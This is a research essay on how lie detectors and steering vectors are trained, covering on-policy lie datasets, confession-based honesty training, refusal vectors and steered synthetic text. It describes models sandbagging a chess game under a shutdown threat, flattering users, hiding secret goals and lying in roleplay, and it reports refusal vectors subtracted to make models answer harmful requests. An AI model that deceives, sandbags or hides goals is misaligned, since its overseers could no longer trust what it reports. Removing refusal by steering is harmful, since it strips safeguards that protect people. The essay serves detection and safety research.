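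Earlier detectors often learned from off-policy lies, written by a person or another model. Hopkins and colleagues got open models to lie on their own. They first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. Then they asked again under pressure and treated an answer that contradicted the first as a possible lie. GPT-5 reviewed these candidates with access to the correct answers. This produced about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings and eight model families.

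In one setting, a model playing a family's publicist denied a criminal conviction that it had correctly reported before. In another, a model sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) by choosing a poor chess move after a warning that it would be shut down if it played too well. Other models agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, or picked an answer because it had a star beside it and then justified the choice without mentioning the star.

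Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether the model had lied. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the rest. On the trained types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and training on more lie types did not help. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with prompting alone.

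The pattern of success suggests that the detectors learned what each setting looked like. Training on cases where a model falsely denied that it could produce ASCII art helped them detect sandbagging at chess, where the model also pretends to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did.

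### How natural examples teach surface features

Text from the model itself can still contain a cue that gives away its label. In the printed chess example, the model is told at the start of the honest transcript that it plays at a rating above 1800, while in the lying one it is threatened with deletion if its rating passes 1200. A detector could tell the two apart by the threat alone, without considering the chess move. It could use the star the same way in that setting. The method that produced the lies leaves a trace in the transcript, much as steering leaves one in the text.

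Mixing settings can give a detector another cue. Every model lied in more than 76% of the sandbagging cases, but in less than about 32% of the cases that tested agreement with the user. Unless the researchers balanced lies and truths within each setting, a detector could do fairly well just by recognising the setting.

Cues like these also occur in naturally collected data. Geirhos and colleagues describe an image classifier that failed to recognise cows on a beach because it had learned to rely on grass. They also describe one that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but was partly identifying the hospital, in some cases from a metal token in the image. This helped because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) found a similar problem in human-written Wikipedia comments. The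 harmless comments were often about Wikipedia's own affairs, so a classifier could treat that topic as a sign of harmlessness. Removing such comments improved performance on other datasets without reducing it on Wikipedia.

A detector trained on steered text may therefore fail a transfer test for reasons unrelated to steering. Its drop in performance is meaningful only when compared with that of a detector trained on natural text and tested on the same new data.

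### Doubts about the labels

The lie detectors may also have failed because some statements labelled as lies were not lies. GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the original labels, and 46% in the setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier statements. Its agreement with a human annotator ranged from 60% on games to 100% on flattery, but each rate is based on only about ten examples.

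Hopkins and colleagues suggest several ways in which a contradiction can fall short of a lie. For example, a model that followed the star may have no access to the cause of its choice, so its explanation is a sincere guess. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise other doubts in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may just be reacting to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A prompt can also change what a model believes for the length of a conversation, and a model that plays a publicist may not be lying. If so, a detector trained on these labels learns to detect a change of role.

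Wrong labels alone could produce a transfer score this low. If a quarter of the labels in a balanced test were wrong at random, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only 0.75, which is close to the result. But random errors would also have limited the scores on the trained lie types, which reached 0.95. If a large share of the labels is wrong, the errors must therefore follow a pattern that the detectors could learn, at least for those types, and that pattern would be another surface feature.

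Better evidence of belief does not seem to solve the problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something and checked in their written reasoning that they knew it. One model assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Three detectors based on activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt, and 0.50 to 0.65 on these trained lies, where guessing would score 0.50. A judge that read the reasoning reached 0.82. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the judge, because they kept only models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

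### Supplied mistakes against a model's own

Natural examples can even transfer worse than artificial ones. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found this in a spring 2026 project described on the forum LessWrong. They too used no steered generator, and they trained a model to be honest instead of training a detector.

They started from a method in *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025). It trains GPT-4.1 on short dialogues in which the model answers a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. After training on 770 such dialogues, the model also admitted to secret goals that its instructions had told it to hide. The F1 score for detecting those goals by questioning the model rose from 0 to 0.98. But the model also learned to give wrong answers.

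Chaurasia and colleagues hoped to avoid this side effect by using mistakes that GPT-4.1 already makes. They asked it each question in a multiple-choice test ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. The on-policy training set used the model's own wrong answers, while the off-policy set used wrong options it had never chosen. Both sets contained the same questions and form of confession, so only the source of the mistake differed.

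| Test | Off-policy mistakes | On-policy mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Confessions to wrong answers minus false confessions, under orders to conceal | 48 points | 5 points |
| Errors on questions that the original model answers correctly | 48% | 11% |

The on-policy model kept its factual accuracy but was no more honest than the original GPT-4.1 when ordered to conceal information. The off-policy model did far better on the tests with secret goals. The post gives the original model's error rate as essentially 0% in one place and 9% in another. The higher figure could come from asking the same questions again, and 11% is close to it.

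Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations and found support for neither. If the problem was that GPT-4.1 treats its own mistakes as correct, training on mistakes it rarely makes should have worked better than training on those it makes most often, but the results were nearly identical. The on-policy model should have accepted wrong answers from other sources if it had learned only to reject its own answers, but both models rejected 89% of those.

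The earlier paper suggests that belief still matters. Li and colleagues trained a version on hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Honesty transferred well when the confessions matched what the model believed, but the transfer mostly disappeared when they matched the truth. GPT-4.1 presumably thinks an option it never chooses is false, so confessing to that option resembles confessing to a lie. Its own answer to a question it gets right about half the time is closer to an honest mistake. The rare mistakes in the LessWrong test were still answers the model sometimes gave, so that test could not separate the effect of complete disbelief from that of an outside source.

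The two texts also use "on-policy" differently. Li and colleagues apply it to the mistakes they supply because the training teaches the model to produce them. When they trained the model only on the confessions and left the wrong answers as fixed context, it revealed no details of its secret goals. The advantage in the LessWrong study may therefore depend on training a model to say something it thinks is false and then admit it, which would also explain the extra factual errors.

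The LessWrong results all come from one closed model, mostly with one random seed, and the concealment test had 100 questions. The supplied mistakes were wrong answers to factual questions, which leave little room for the repetition or strained phrasing of steered text. This training also makes the model imitate the mistakes before confessing to them, whereas DPO pushes a model away from the undesirable response, so an artifact in that response would have a different effect.

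## Directions extracted from different sets of examples

Another way to test what a direction represents is to extract it again from different examples. If pairs from a new source give much the same direction, the old source probably contributed little to it. Most studies of this kind use no steered text, so they are evidence only by analogy. They do show how much a direction changes without steering, which is a necessary baseline for comparing directions from steered and natural text.

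### Vectors from multiple-choice pairs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to examine how steering effects vary between questions, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They applied the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 datasets, most of them model-written questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. They added each resulting vector to Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at several strengths and measured how quickly the answer showing the trait became more likely, relative to the other answer, as the strength increased.

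The results varied widely, even within one dataset. For several traits, the vector made the trait's answer less likely instead of more likely on almost half of the questions.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised the answers so that A and B (and Yes and No, where those were the options) showed the trait equally often, but the vectors still worked better when the answer showing the trait had a particular letter. That letter was B for a dataset about accepting neutral changes to one's goals and A for one about self-awareness.

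This bias is odd, because in balanced data any constant difference between A and B cancels out in the average. It probably arises when the model processes the added vector, whose effect can depend on the rest of the text. Balancing a feature across the two sides is the obvious remedy for a confound, but here it did not remove the feature's influence. Pairs with a steered generator on only one side lack even this balancing.

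How well a vector worked depended more on the dataset than on the model. Datasets that gave effective vectors for Llama 2 mostly did so for Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors also tended to keep working when the prompt changed, but less well if the model behaved differently under the new prompt. This is a drawback because steering is meant to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

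### What predicts a reliable vector

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for properties of the training pairs that predict whether a vector will work. They used Llama 2 and 36 multiple-choice datasets of the same kind. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

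One of the two measurements that predicted success was agreement among pairs, defined as the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. In the datasets that gave the best steering, most differences pointed roughly the same way, while in the worst ones many were nearly at right angles to the average.

The other measurement is how well the two sides separate along the vector:

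$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the two sides' average positions along the vector, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. A large $d'$ means the two sides barely overlap. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

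Both measurements are tempting as quality checks for steered pairs, but a strong generator artifact could improve them without improving the concept. This is an inference from the constant-artifact model in the theory section, not a finding of Braun and colleagues. Suppose that every pair differs by one unit of toxicity, plus random noise of length 2 at right angles to it. The cosine between a single difference and the average is then

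$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.45$$

If every pair also contains the same artifact, with length 2 and at right angles to both toxicity and the noise, the length of the average difference grows from 1 to $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.24), and the agreement rises to $\sqrt{5}/3$ (about 0.75). If the spread within each side is equal in all directions, $d'$ also becomes 2.24 times as large. But the cosine between the vector and toxicity falls from 1 to 0.45.

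The two measurements probably worked for Braun and colleagues because the texts in each pair differed only in the answer token and the answers were balanced, which left little room for an artifact. When a steered generator writes one side of each pair, high agreement may only mean that the generator is consistent.

### Refusal vectors from seven datasets

The most systematic comparison of sources is *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026). It tests the hypothesis that the best examples for building a steering vector are those the model learned from, using refusal as the test case. The experiments used Tülu-3-8B because its fine-tuning data are public. The control was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but undisclosed fine-tuning data.

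Bodin and colleagues built one vector from each of seven safety datasets, using 128 examples with refusals and 128 with compliant replies. The two sides have different prompts, so the examples aren't contrast pairs in the strict sense. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before any reply. They used the replies only to sort the examples into the two sides, so the replies' style could not enter the vector directly. The seven vectors differed mainly in the prompts used to build them.

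They tested each vector by subtracting it on two benchmarks of harmful requests, where the model should start to comply, and adding it on three benchmarks of harmless requests, where it should start to refuse. Each benchmark had 100 prompts. A prompt counted as flipped if, according to a judge model, at least one steering strength changed the model's behaviour without making the text degenerate. Steerability is the share of prompts flipped, averaged over the two kinds of request. It excludes prompts where the unsteered model already showed the target behaviour.

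| Source of the examples | In Tülu's training data? | Steerability, Tülu | Steerability, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of training | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot | Refusals only | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |
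| CoCoNot, both sides from training data | Yes | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| Written refusal pairs, average over the answer | No | 0.459 | 0.089 |
| Random direction | – | 0.182 | 0.083 |
| Written refusal pairs, answer letter | No | 0.168 | 0.033 |

The first seven rows are the main comparison. These scores overstate how well a working system would do, because each prompt is scored at its own best strength, while such a system would have to use one strength chosen in advance. That may be why even a random direction flips some prompts.

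Bodin and colleagues conclude that Tülu's own training data give stronger vectors, which is true on average, by 0.066, but I doubt that training on the data is the reason. The external dataset HH-RLHF gives stronger vectors than two of the three datasets from Tülu's training mixture. The average gap is larger on Llama, at 0.090, although Llama isn't known to have trained on any of these datasets. Most of Tülu's gap also comes from one weak dataset, Do-Not-Answer, and without it the gap would be about 0.012.

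CoCoNot's refusals gave almost identical results whether or not Tülu had trained on them. However, the rows left out of Tülu's training include no compliant examples, so the two vectors may share the same compliant examples. When both the refusals and the compliant examples came from Tülu's training data, steerability dropped to 0.658, lower than for any of the seven main vectors.

The seven vectors are more convincing evidence that refusal steering still works when the source dataset changes. Six of them flipped more than 90% of the prompts on Tülu, and the datasets rank in nearly the same order on both models. The Do-Not-Answer vector may be weaker because the dataset's two sets of examples differ less in harmfulness. For instance, one of its compliant examples is an answer to the question "Why are all politicians corrupt?"

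### Bias from mixed sources

For models whose training data are secret, Bodin and colleagues tried to pick out likely training examples from a larger pool. They used membership inference, which scores a text by signs that the model saw it in training, such as the model assigning it an unusually high probability. Their analysis of this selection applies to any mixture of sources, including a mix of natural and steered text.

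Consider one side of the contrast. A share $\pi$ of its examples comes from the source we want, and the rest comes from another source whose average activation is shifted by $\mu_\varepsilon$. If we average everything, the error is

$$\text{bias}_{\text{all}} = (1-\pi)\,\mu_\varepsilon$$

Now suppose that a filter keeps a share $t$ of the wanted examples and a smaller share $f$ of the others. The error becomes

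$$\text{bias}_{\text{selected}} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}\,\mu_\varepsilon$$

The fraction is the share of remaining examples that are unwanted. In Bodin and colleagues' worked case, half the examples are wanted, and the filter keeps 80% of the wanted examples and 10% of the unwanted ones. Out of 100 examples, 40 wanted and 5 unwanted ones remain. The unwanted share falls from 50% to 11%, so the bias shrinks to about 22% of its original size.

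If the unwanted source is a steered generator, $\mu_\varepsilon$ is its artifact. Two practical conclusions then follow from the formula, though Bodin and colleagues do not draw them. First, filtering can help only if some of the undesirable text is natural. In the PPLM pairs none of it is, so $\pi$ is zero and the bias stays at $\mu_\varepsilon$ however good the filter is. Second, it may be better to have the steered generator write part of both sides. The final vector's bias is the difference between the two sides' biases, so it cancels if the same artifact makes up the same share of each.

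The formula assumes that filtering leaves each source's average unchanged, but this assumption failed when Bodin and colleagues tested it. They recomputed the vector using only the third of each dataset with the highest membership scores. Vectors from random thirds pointed in almost the same direction as the full dataset's vector, with a typical cosine of 0.99 on Tülu, but those from the highest-scoring thirds diverged from it.

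One score adjusts a reply's probability for how easily the reply compresses. Selecting examples by this score shifted Tülu's refusals by 0.61 standard deviations along the refusal direction and its compliant examples by −0.11. This raised $d'$ from 3.29 to 3.57, so the refusals and compliant examples appeared better separated even though the score doesn't measure refusal. A filter that removes text with steering artifacts could have the same problem, since the most heavily steered texts may also be the most toxic.

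A vector can steer poorly when the source of its examples is correlated with their labels. In the worst selection, Bodin and colleagues pooled the seven datasets and used one membership score to choose 128 refusals and 128 compliant examples for Llama's vector. WildJailbreak supplied 29 of the refusals and 74 of the compliant examples, while CoCoNot supplied 41 refusals and 5 compliant examples, so the vector partly contrasted WildJailbreak with CoCoNot. Its steerability was 0.489, compared with an average of 0.943 for random selections of the same size.

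The mismatch in sources is probably only part of the explanation. This score also favoured refusals unusually close to the compliant side, which weakens the contrast. Two other selections had a milder mismatch and did better, at 0.885 and 0.837. On Tülu, the top selections steered about as well as random ones.

### How much a cosine can tell

The vectors from different datasets have an average cosine of about 0.76 on Tülu and 0.77 on Llama. Vectors from random thirds of one dataset agree so closely that sampling noise can't explain the lower cosines between datasets, so each dataset must contribute something of its own. If each vector were the sum of a common part and an unrelated part of constant size, the unrelated part would make up about 24% of the vector's squared length. That part could reflect a different kind of harmful request, a writing style, or how the dataset's harmless prompts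 were chosen.

But vectors can differ far more than this and still have similar effects. Braun and colleagues extracted vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no prompt type steered clearly better than the others. Vectors can also be trained instead of computed as averages, and *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports low cosines between vectors trained on the same task with different random seeds.

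A fairly high cosine also doesn't guarantee a useful direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors built from different datasets and intended to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In Qwen-3.5 9B, their cosines were between 0.30 and 0.64, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour. The vectors may have been similar because of something the datasets had in common other than faithfulness.

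Directions can look alike because they come from a common source. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examines emotion directions in a speech model, built from recordings of ten speakers. When all the directions came from the same ten voices, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was due to shared speaker identity. Comparing directions built from half of the speakers with directions built from the other half revealed this. In that comparison, the two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, so a change of voice mattered almost as much as a change of emotion. Sadness was much more distinct, with a cosine between its two directions that was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion.

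The same design would work for steered text, with generators in place of speakers. Researchers could extract a toxicity direction from the text of each of two steered generators, and a flattery direction from the text of the first. If the first generator's toxicity direction were more similar to its flattery direction than to the second generator's toxicity direction, the generator would be contributing more to the direction than the concept does.

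### Where researchers read the activation

Two directions can also differ because researchers recorded the activations at different points in the text. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the recording point while keeping the steering procedure fixed. They steered three models toward 20 targets, such as mentioning dogs, using many emojis or refusing. They counted an output as a success only if it showed the target and remained readable.

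Ye and colleagues' best basic method used a prompt that asked for the behaviour and recorded the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had answered. This method succeeded in 47.6% of cases on average, compared with 19.8% for averaging activations over a finished answer that showed the behaviour, without the prompt. They conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, and that text in which the behaviour has already appeared is a weaker source.

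The vectors from the written pairs did badly in the table of refusal vectors, but Bodin and colleagues extracted them from the answers and the seven main vectors from the end of the prompt. The difference in steerability may be due as much to where the vectors were extracted as to the examples.

The position where activations are read also affects how artifacts can influence them. At the end of a prompt, the steered generator hasn't produced any text yet, so its artifacts can't directly affect the activation. An average over the undesirable text includes the activations at every repeated phrase and overused word. ProFS reads its embeddings at the last token of that text, after all of these, so they can influence the embeddings too.

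Persona vectors average activations over the whole response. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) builds them from a model's replies to instructions to show a trait and instructions to avoid it. The same model writes both sets of replies without steering, so they have no steering artifacts, but they still have artifacts from the instructions. For example, a model told to be evil may write like a stage villain, and the vector would then include theatrical phrasing. Ye and colleagues note that the persona study reached a different conclusion about which source text works best, and that it covered only a few traits.

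Matching the two sides more closely seems to help. Ye and colleagues took the activation for a prompt that led up to the target behaviour and subtracted the activation for only its last question and unfinished answer. The text near the point of measurement was therefore identical, and only the earlier instruction and worked examples differed. For vectors computed as averages, this raised the success rate from 60% with ordinary contrasting examples to 86% in Gemma 2, and from 35% to 55% in Llama 3.1. All these rates are for the best layer and steering strength found in a search.

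### Refusal vectors trained on steered replies

One study of refusal did use steered text, although for a different purpose. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three vectors in each of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first vector was the average difference between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They trained the other two on 256 prompts of each kind with replies. They trained one to make the desired replies more probable, and the other on preferred and dispreferred replies with a method similar to DPO.

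The models would not normally comply with the harmful prompts, so Cheng and colleagues steered them with the first vector to get compliant replies. They got refusals of harmless prompts by adding an instruction to treat the question as dangerous, and used the models' normal replies for the rest. They then removed by hand any replies that did not show the intended behaviour.

The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but they worked about equally well:

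| Vector | Gemma: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 2% |
| Average difference between prompts | 80% | 85% |
| Trained on desired replies | 84% | 83% |
| Trained on preferences | 80% | 81% |

The vectors also acted through much the same parts of the model. Cheng and colleagues traced which connections between components carry the effect of steering, and found that about a tenth of the connections reproduce 85% of the effect. The sets found for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%, and the set found for one vector also worked for the others.

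The vectors still controlled refusal despite being learned partly from steered replies, which is encouraging for steered data. The result is weaker evidence that they learned refusal independently of the steering, because the first vector produced the compliant replies. The other two were therefore partly trained to reproduce its effects, so some overlap in the connections is expected. The low cosines can't be attributed to the steered text, because the extraction method changed along with the data.

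The replies may also have contained fewer artifacts than most steered text. Cheng and colleagues trained on only the first 64 tokens of each reply, because refusals usually appear early, and repetition has little room to build up in so short a passage.

Successful steering would not rule out an artifact. Cheng and colleagues set 85% of the coordinates of Gemma's vectors and about 96% of Llama's to zero and kept most of the effect on refusal. An artifact could occupy many of those coordinates, and a test that only counts refusals would miss it.

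## Experiments that replace real undesirable text with steered text

Cheng and colleagues trained refusal vectors on steered replies, and the vectors worked well, but the study did not compare them with vectors trained on natural replies. A replacement experiment makes that comparison. Researchers take a training set that contains real undesirable text and make a second version in which steered text replaces it and everything else stays the same. They then train detectors on each version and test them all on real text. Deshpande and colleagues did this for four kinds of undesirable answer. They believe theirs is the first study to evaluate activation steering by the detectors trained on its output.

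### How the replacement worked

The four traits were hallucination (inaccurate or invented facts), sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of accuracy), unfaithfulness (claims that a supplied document does not support) and toxicity. The examples of hallucination and sycophancy came from the contrast pairs of Panickssery and colleagues. For unfaithfulness, Deshpande and colleagues used RAGTruth, a set of answers in which annotators had marked unsupported passages. For toxicity, they used RealToxicityPrompts and counted a continuation as toxic if its toxicity score was at or above the 60th percentile and harmless if at or below the 40th, so the toxic examples probably include many mild cases.

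They extracted the steering vectors in four ways. The first took the average difference between the two sides, and the second rescaled that vector to a length of one. The third used the weights of a linear probe. The fourth, Recursive Feature Machines, repeatedly fits a more flexible classifier and takes the direction to which its output is most sensitive. They added the vectors at every layer of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model.

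The smaller model then wrote one answer of up to 256 tokens for each training prompt. The prompts asked for a normal, good answer, so the trait could come only from the steering. These answers replaced the original undesirable ones in equal numbers, and the original good answers stayed. Deshpande and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each version of the data to answer whether a response showed the trait, and tested it on unsteered responses. Combining four traits, four extraction methods and seven steering strengths produced 112 detectors. For comparison, they trained one detector per trait on the original data and another on answers that OLMo-2 wrote when told to misbehave.

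The source datasets are older than OLMo-2, so none of the good answers came from that model. In the steered training sets, the "undesirable" label therefore coincides with both steering and OLMo-2's ordinary style. In the prompted sets, the label coincides with OLMo-2's style but not with steering, though these sets have artifacts of their own.

### What stronger steering did to the text

Before training any detectors, Deshpande and colleagues generated text at ten steering strengths. A language model rated how clearly each response showed the trait, a score they call steering success, and a separate reward model rated the response's coherence. As steering strength increased, steering success rose on average and coherence fell.

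The experiments measured variety both within single texts and across whole sets. Variety across a set was measured by how far a compression program could shrink all the texts together, since similar texts compress more. It fell sharply as steering strength increased in seven of the eight combinations of trait and model, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy on the smaller model. Variety of vocabulary within single texts fell much less, and hardly changed for unfaithfulness and toxicity. Someone who reads a few steered answers could therefore easily miss how similar they are as a set, while a detector is exposed to that similarity in every training batch.

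Stronger steering toward hallucination with the plain average difference made the 7-billion-parameter model's answers shorter (a correlation of −0.79) and the 32-billion-parameter model's answers longer (0.58). A detector that learned to treat short answers as hallucinated from the smaller model's text would therefore be wrong about the larger model's. On a combined score for success, coherence and variety, the smaller model did significantly better in eight of 16 comparisons and the larger one in two.

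### How well the detectors worked

Steered text never performed as well as the original data. The table gives AUROC on unsteered test responses, using the best of the 28 steered runs for each trait.

| Trait | Original text | Prompted text | Best steered text | Loss against original | Steered runs better than prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.01 | 2 of 28 |
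| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 0.16 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 0.07 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0.11 | 0 of 28 |

The best steered text beat prompted text for three of the four traits, but only 29 of the 112 runs beat prompting. Another 24 runs steered toward unfaithfulness at a single layer, and 12 of those beat prompting. The total is therefore 41 of 136.

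Two of the three wins, those for hallucination and sycophancy, are weakly supported. Every AUROC that Deshpande and colleagues list for these two traits is a multiple of 0.0002, as it would be if the test had 50 undesirable and 50 good answers. With so few answers, an AUROC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gain of 0.04 for sycophancy could be chance. The gain for hallucination is equivalent to ranking five more of the 2,500 possible pairs correctly. The best steered run was also chosen from 28 by its test score, while prompting had only one attempt. If we choose the hallucination run by its validation score instead, its test AUROC is 0.988, just below prompting.

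The result for unfaithfulness is firmer because it holds in most runs, but steering may not fully explain it. The instructions for the prompted answers limited them to about three sentences for unfaithfulness, five for hallucination and two for the other traits. If the good answers are longer, length reveals the label in the prompted set.

For toxicity, the same limit may have helped prompting. RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentences cut in two, so a good continuation is only part of a sentence, while a steered one could be up to 256 tokens long. Steering also had only a weak effect on this trait. The correlation between steering strength and success averaged only 0.12 for one model and 0.14 for the other, so many of the "toxic" training texts may not have been toxic.

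### More of the trait, worse detectors

Across the 28 runs for each trait, steering success correlated negatively with the detector's AUROC (−0.77 for hallucination, −0.41 for sycophancy, −0.57 for unfaithfulness and −0.79 for toxicity). This is surprising because text that shows the trait more clearly should make better training data.

This is partly because each correlation pools four extraction methods. For hallucination, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.988 at the lowest strength to 0.645 at the highest with the plain average difference, but rose from about 0.94 to 0.99 with the other three methods. The plain vector probably steers much more strongly at the same nominal strength, since its steering success also rose far more steeply. The negative correlation for hallucination therefore seems to come mainly from one method that steers too strongly, and moderate increases in strength improved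 the detectors.

Coherence was a better predictor for three traits, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.88, but for sycophancy its correlation was −0.69. Deshpande and colleagues recommend tuning the steering to maximise the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, which is low if any of the three is low. One version of this score correlated with AUROC at 0.27 to 0.43, so it accounts for at most a fifth of the variation. The correlations were higher in the single-layer runs, at 0.62 to 0.65.

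These results are evidence against the idea that the steered text contained too little of the trait, at least for hallucination at high strengths. They don't show what did go wrong, because steering strength affects coherence, variety and generator artifacts at once.

### Why a lower AUROC does not identify the cause

Deshpande and colleagues measured how much worse results get when a steered generator writes the undesirable text. Results could worsen because the steered text is too uniform, because it lacks or exaggerates the trait, or because the detectors learned to recognise the text's source.

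The constant-artifact example shows how alike these causes can look. The sides there differ by 1 in toxicity and 0.8 in the artifact, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.4, and the best linear detector weights the artifact five times as heavily as toxicity. If both features follow a normal distribution, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{gap between the sides}}{\sqrt{2}\times\text{standard deviation}}\right)$$

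where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On text from the same generator, the gap in the detector's score is $1 + 5 \times 0.8 = 5$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 25 \times 0.16} \approx 2.24$, so the AUROC is 0.94. On unsteered text, the artifact no longer separates the sides. The gap shrinks to 1 and the AUROC to 0.62, while a detector that used only toxicity would get 0.76.

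A detector could also score 0.62 without learning the artifact if it learned an exaggerated version of toxicity, with a cosine of 0.45 to real toxicity. The score would then result from the wrong content rather than from the text's source.

AUROC doesn't show the detectors' raw scores, which would be more informative. A detector that had learned only to recognize steered text would give all the test responses low scores, because none of them is steered.

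Deshpande and colleagues replaced the real undesirable text because they learned little from adding steered text to the original data. When the real undesirable examples stayed in the training set, AUROC stayed near its original level even if the steered text was poor. This is reassuring for anyone who has some real examples, but a test without harmless steered text cannot show whether the detector has also learned to flag steering.

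### The two-by-two design

To separate the trait from the source, researchers need text for all four combinations of the two:

| | Steered | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| **Trait present** | Text steered toward the trait | Natural undesirable text |
| **Trait absent** | Text steered toward a harmless trait | Ordinary good text |

The usual training set fills only the top left and bottom right cells, but a test set should fill all four. The effect of the trait on a detector's score is then the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the source is the average difference between the columns. For example, the direction $(1, 0.8)$ gave scores of 1.28 and 0.78 in the top row and 0.50 and 0 in the bottom row, so the effect of the trait is 0.78 and the effect of the source is 0.50.

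The harmless steered text is essential because ordinary text from the same model has the generator's general style but none of the marks of steering. Steering toward the harmless trait should also be as strong as steering toward the undesirable one, or it will leave fainter marks. Using several harmless traits, such as formality, politeness and an interest in space, is safer because a detector could learn that polite text is good if politeness were the only one.

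Researchers can use the same cells to find out why AUROC fell by repeating the replacement experiment with the good answers also steered, toward harmless traits. Steering then no longer predicts the label, so AUROC on real text should rise if the detector had been relying on whether text was steered. If AUROC fell because the steered undesirable text is too uniform or has the wrong content, steering the good answers shouldn't help much.

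Researchers could check the content by having people read the steered text and discard any that lacks the trait. To test the effect of variety, they could remove examples from the real undesirable text until it is as uniform as the steered text, then see whether a detector trained on the remaining examples loses as much performance as one trained on the steered text.

No published study seems to fill all four cells with steered text, but several fill some of them.

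### Text steered toward harmless traits

*Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) compared the two cells in the bottom row to test whether steering could serve as a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies machine-written text. Two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, answered 200 prompts with and without steering toward formality, complexity, positive sentiment or a random direction. Another model paraphrased the answers sentence by sentence, and a probe then classified the paraphrased answers as steered or unsteered.

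When the added vector was 40% as long as the activation, the probe recognised text steered in the random direction with an AUROC of 0.86 on Llama and 0.97 on Qwen. The figures were 0.70 and 0.90 for formality, and 0.59 and 0.68 for complexity. Text steered in a meaningless direction was therefore at least as easy to recognise as text steered in most meaningful ones, which is strong evidence that steering leaves traces unrelated to the trait. Some of these traces are in surface features, since a probe that used only features such as length, punctuation and variety of words reached 0.90 for the random direction on Qwen.

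When the steering vector was only 10% as long as the activation, the probe's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.65, so it found little trace of the steering. But paraphrasing may have removed some traces, and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter detector could pick up more than a linear probe. Steering this weak may also fail to produce the undesirable trait.

Harmless steered text is a good control only if different steering directions leave some of the same marks on the text. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *When Steering Shifts Discourse* that many marks are shared. They steered three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters toward and away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. A language model scored the steered and unsteered answers on 15 qualities, including formality and repetition.

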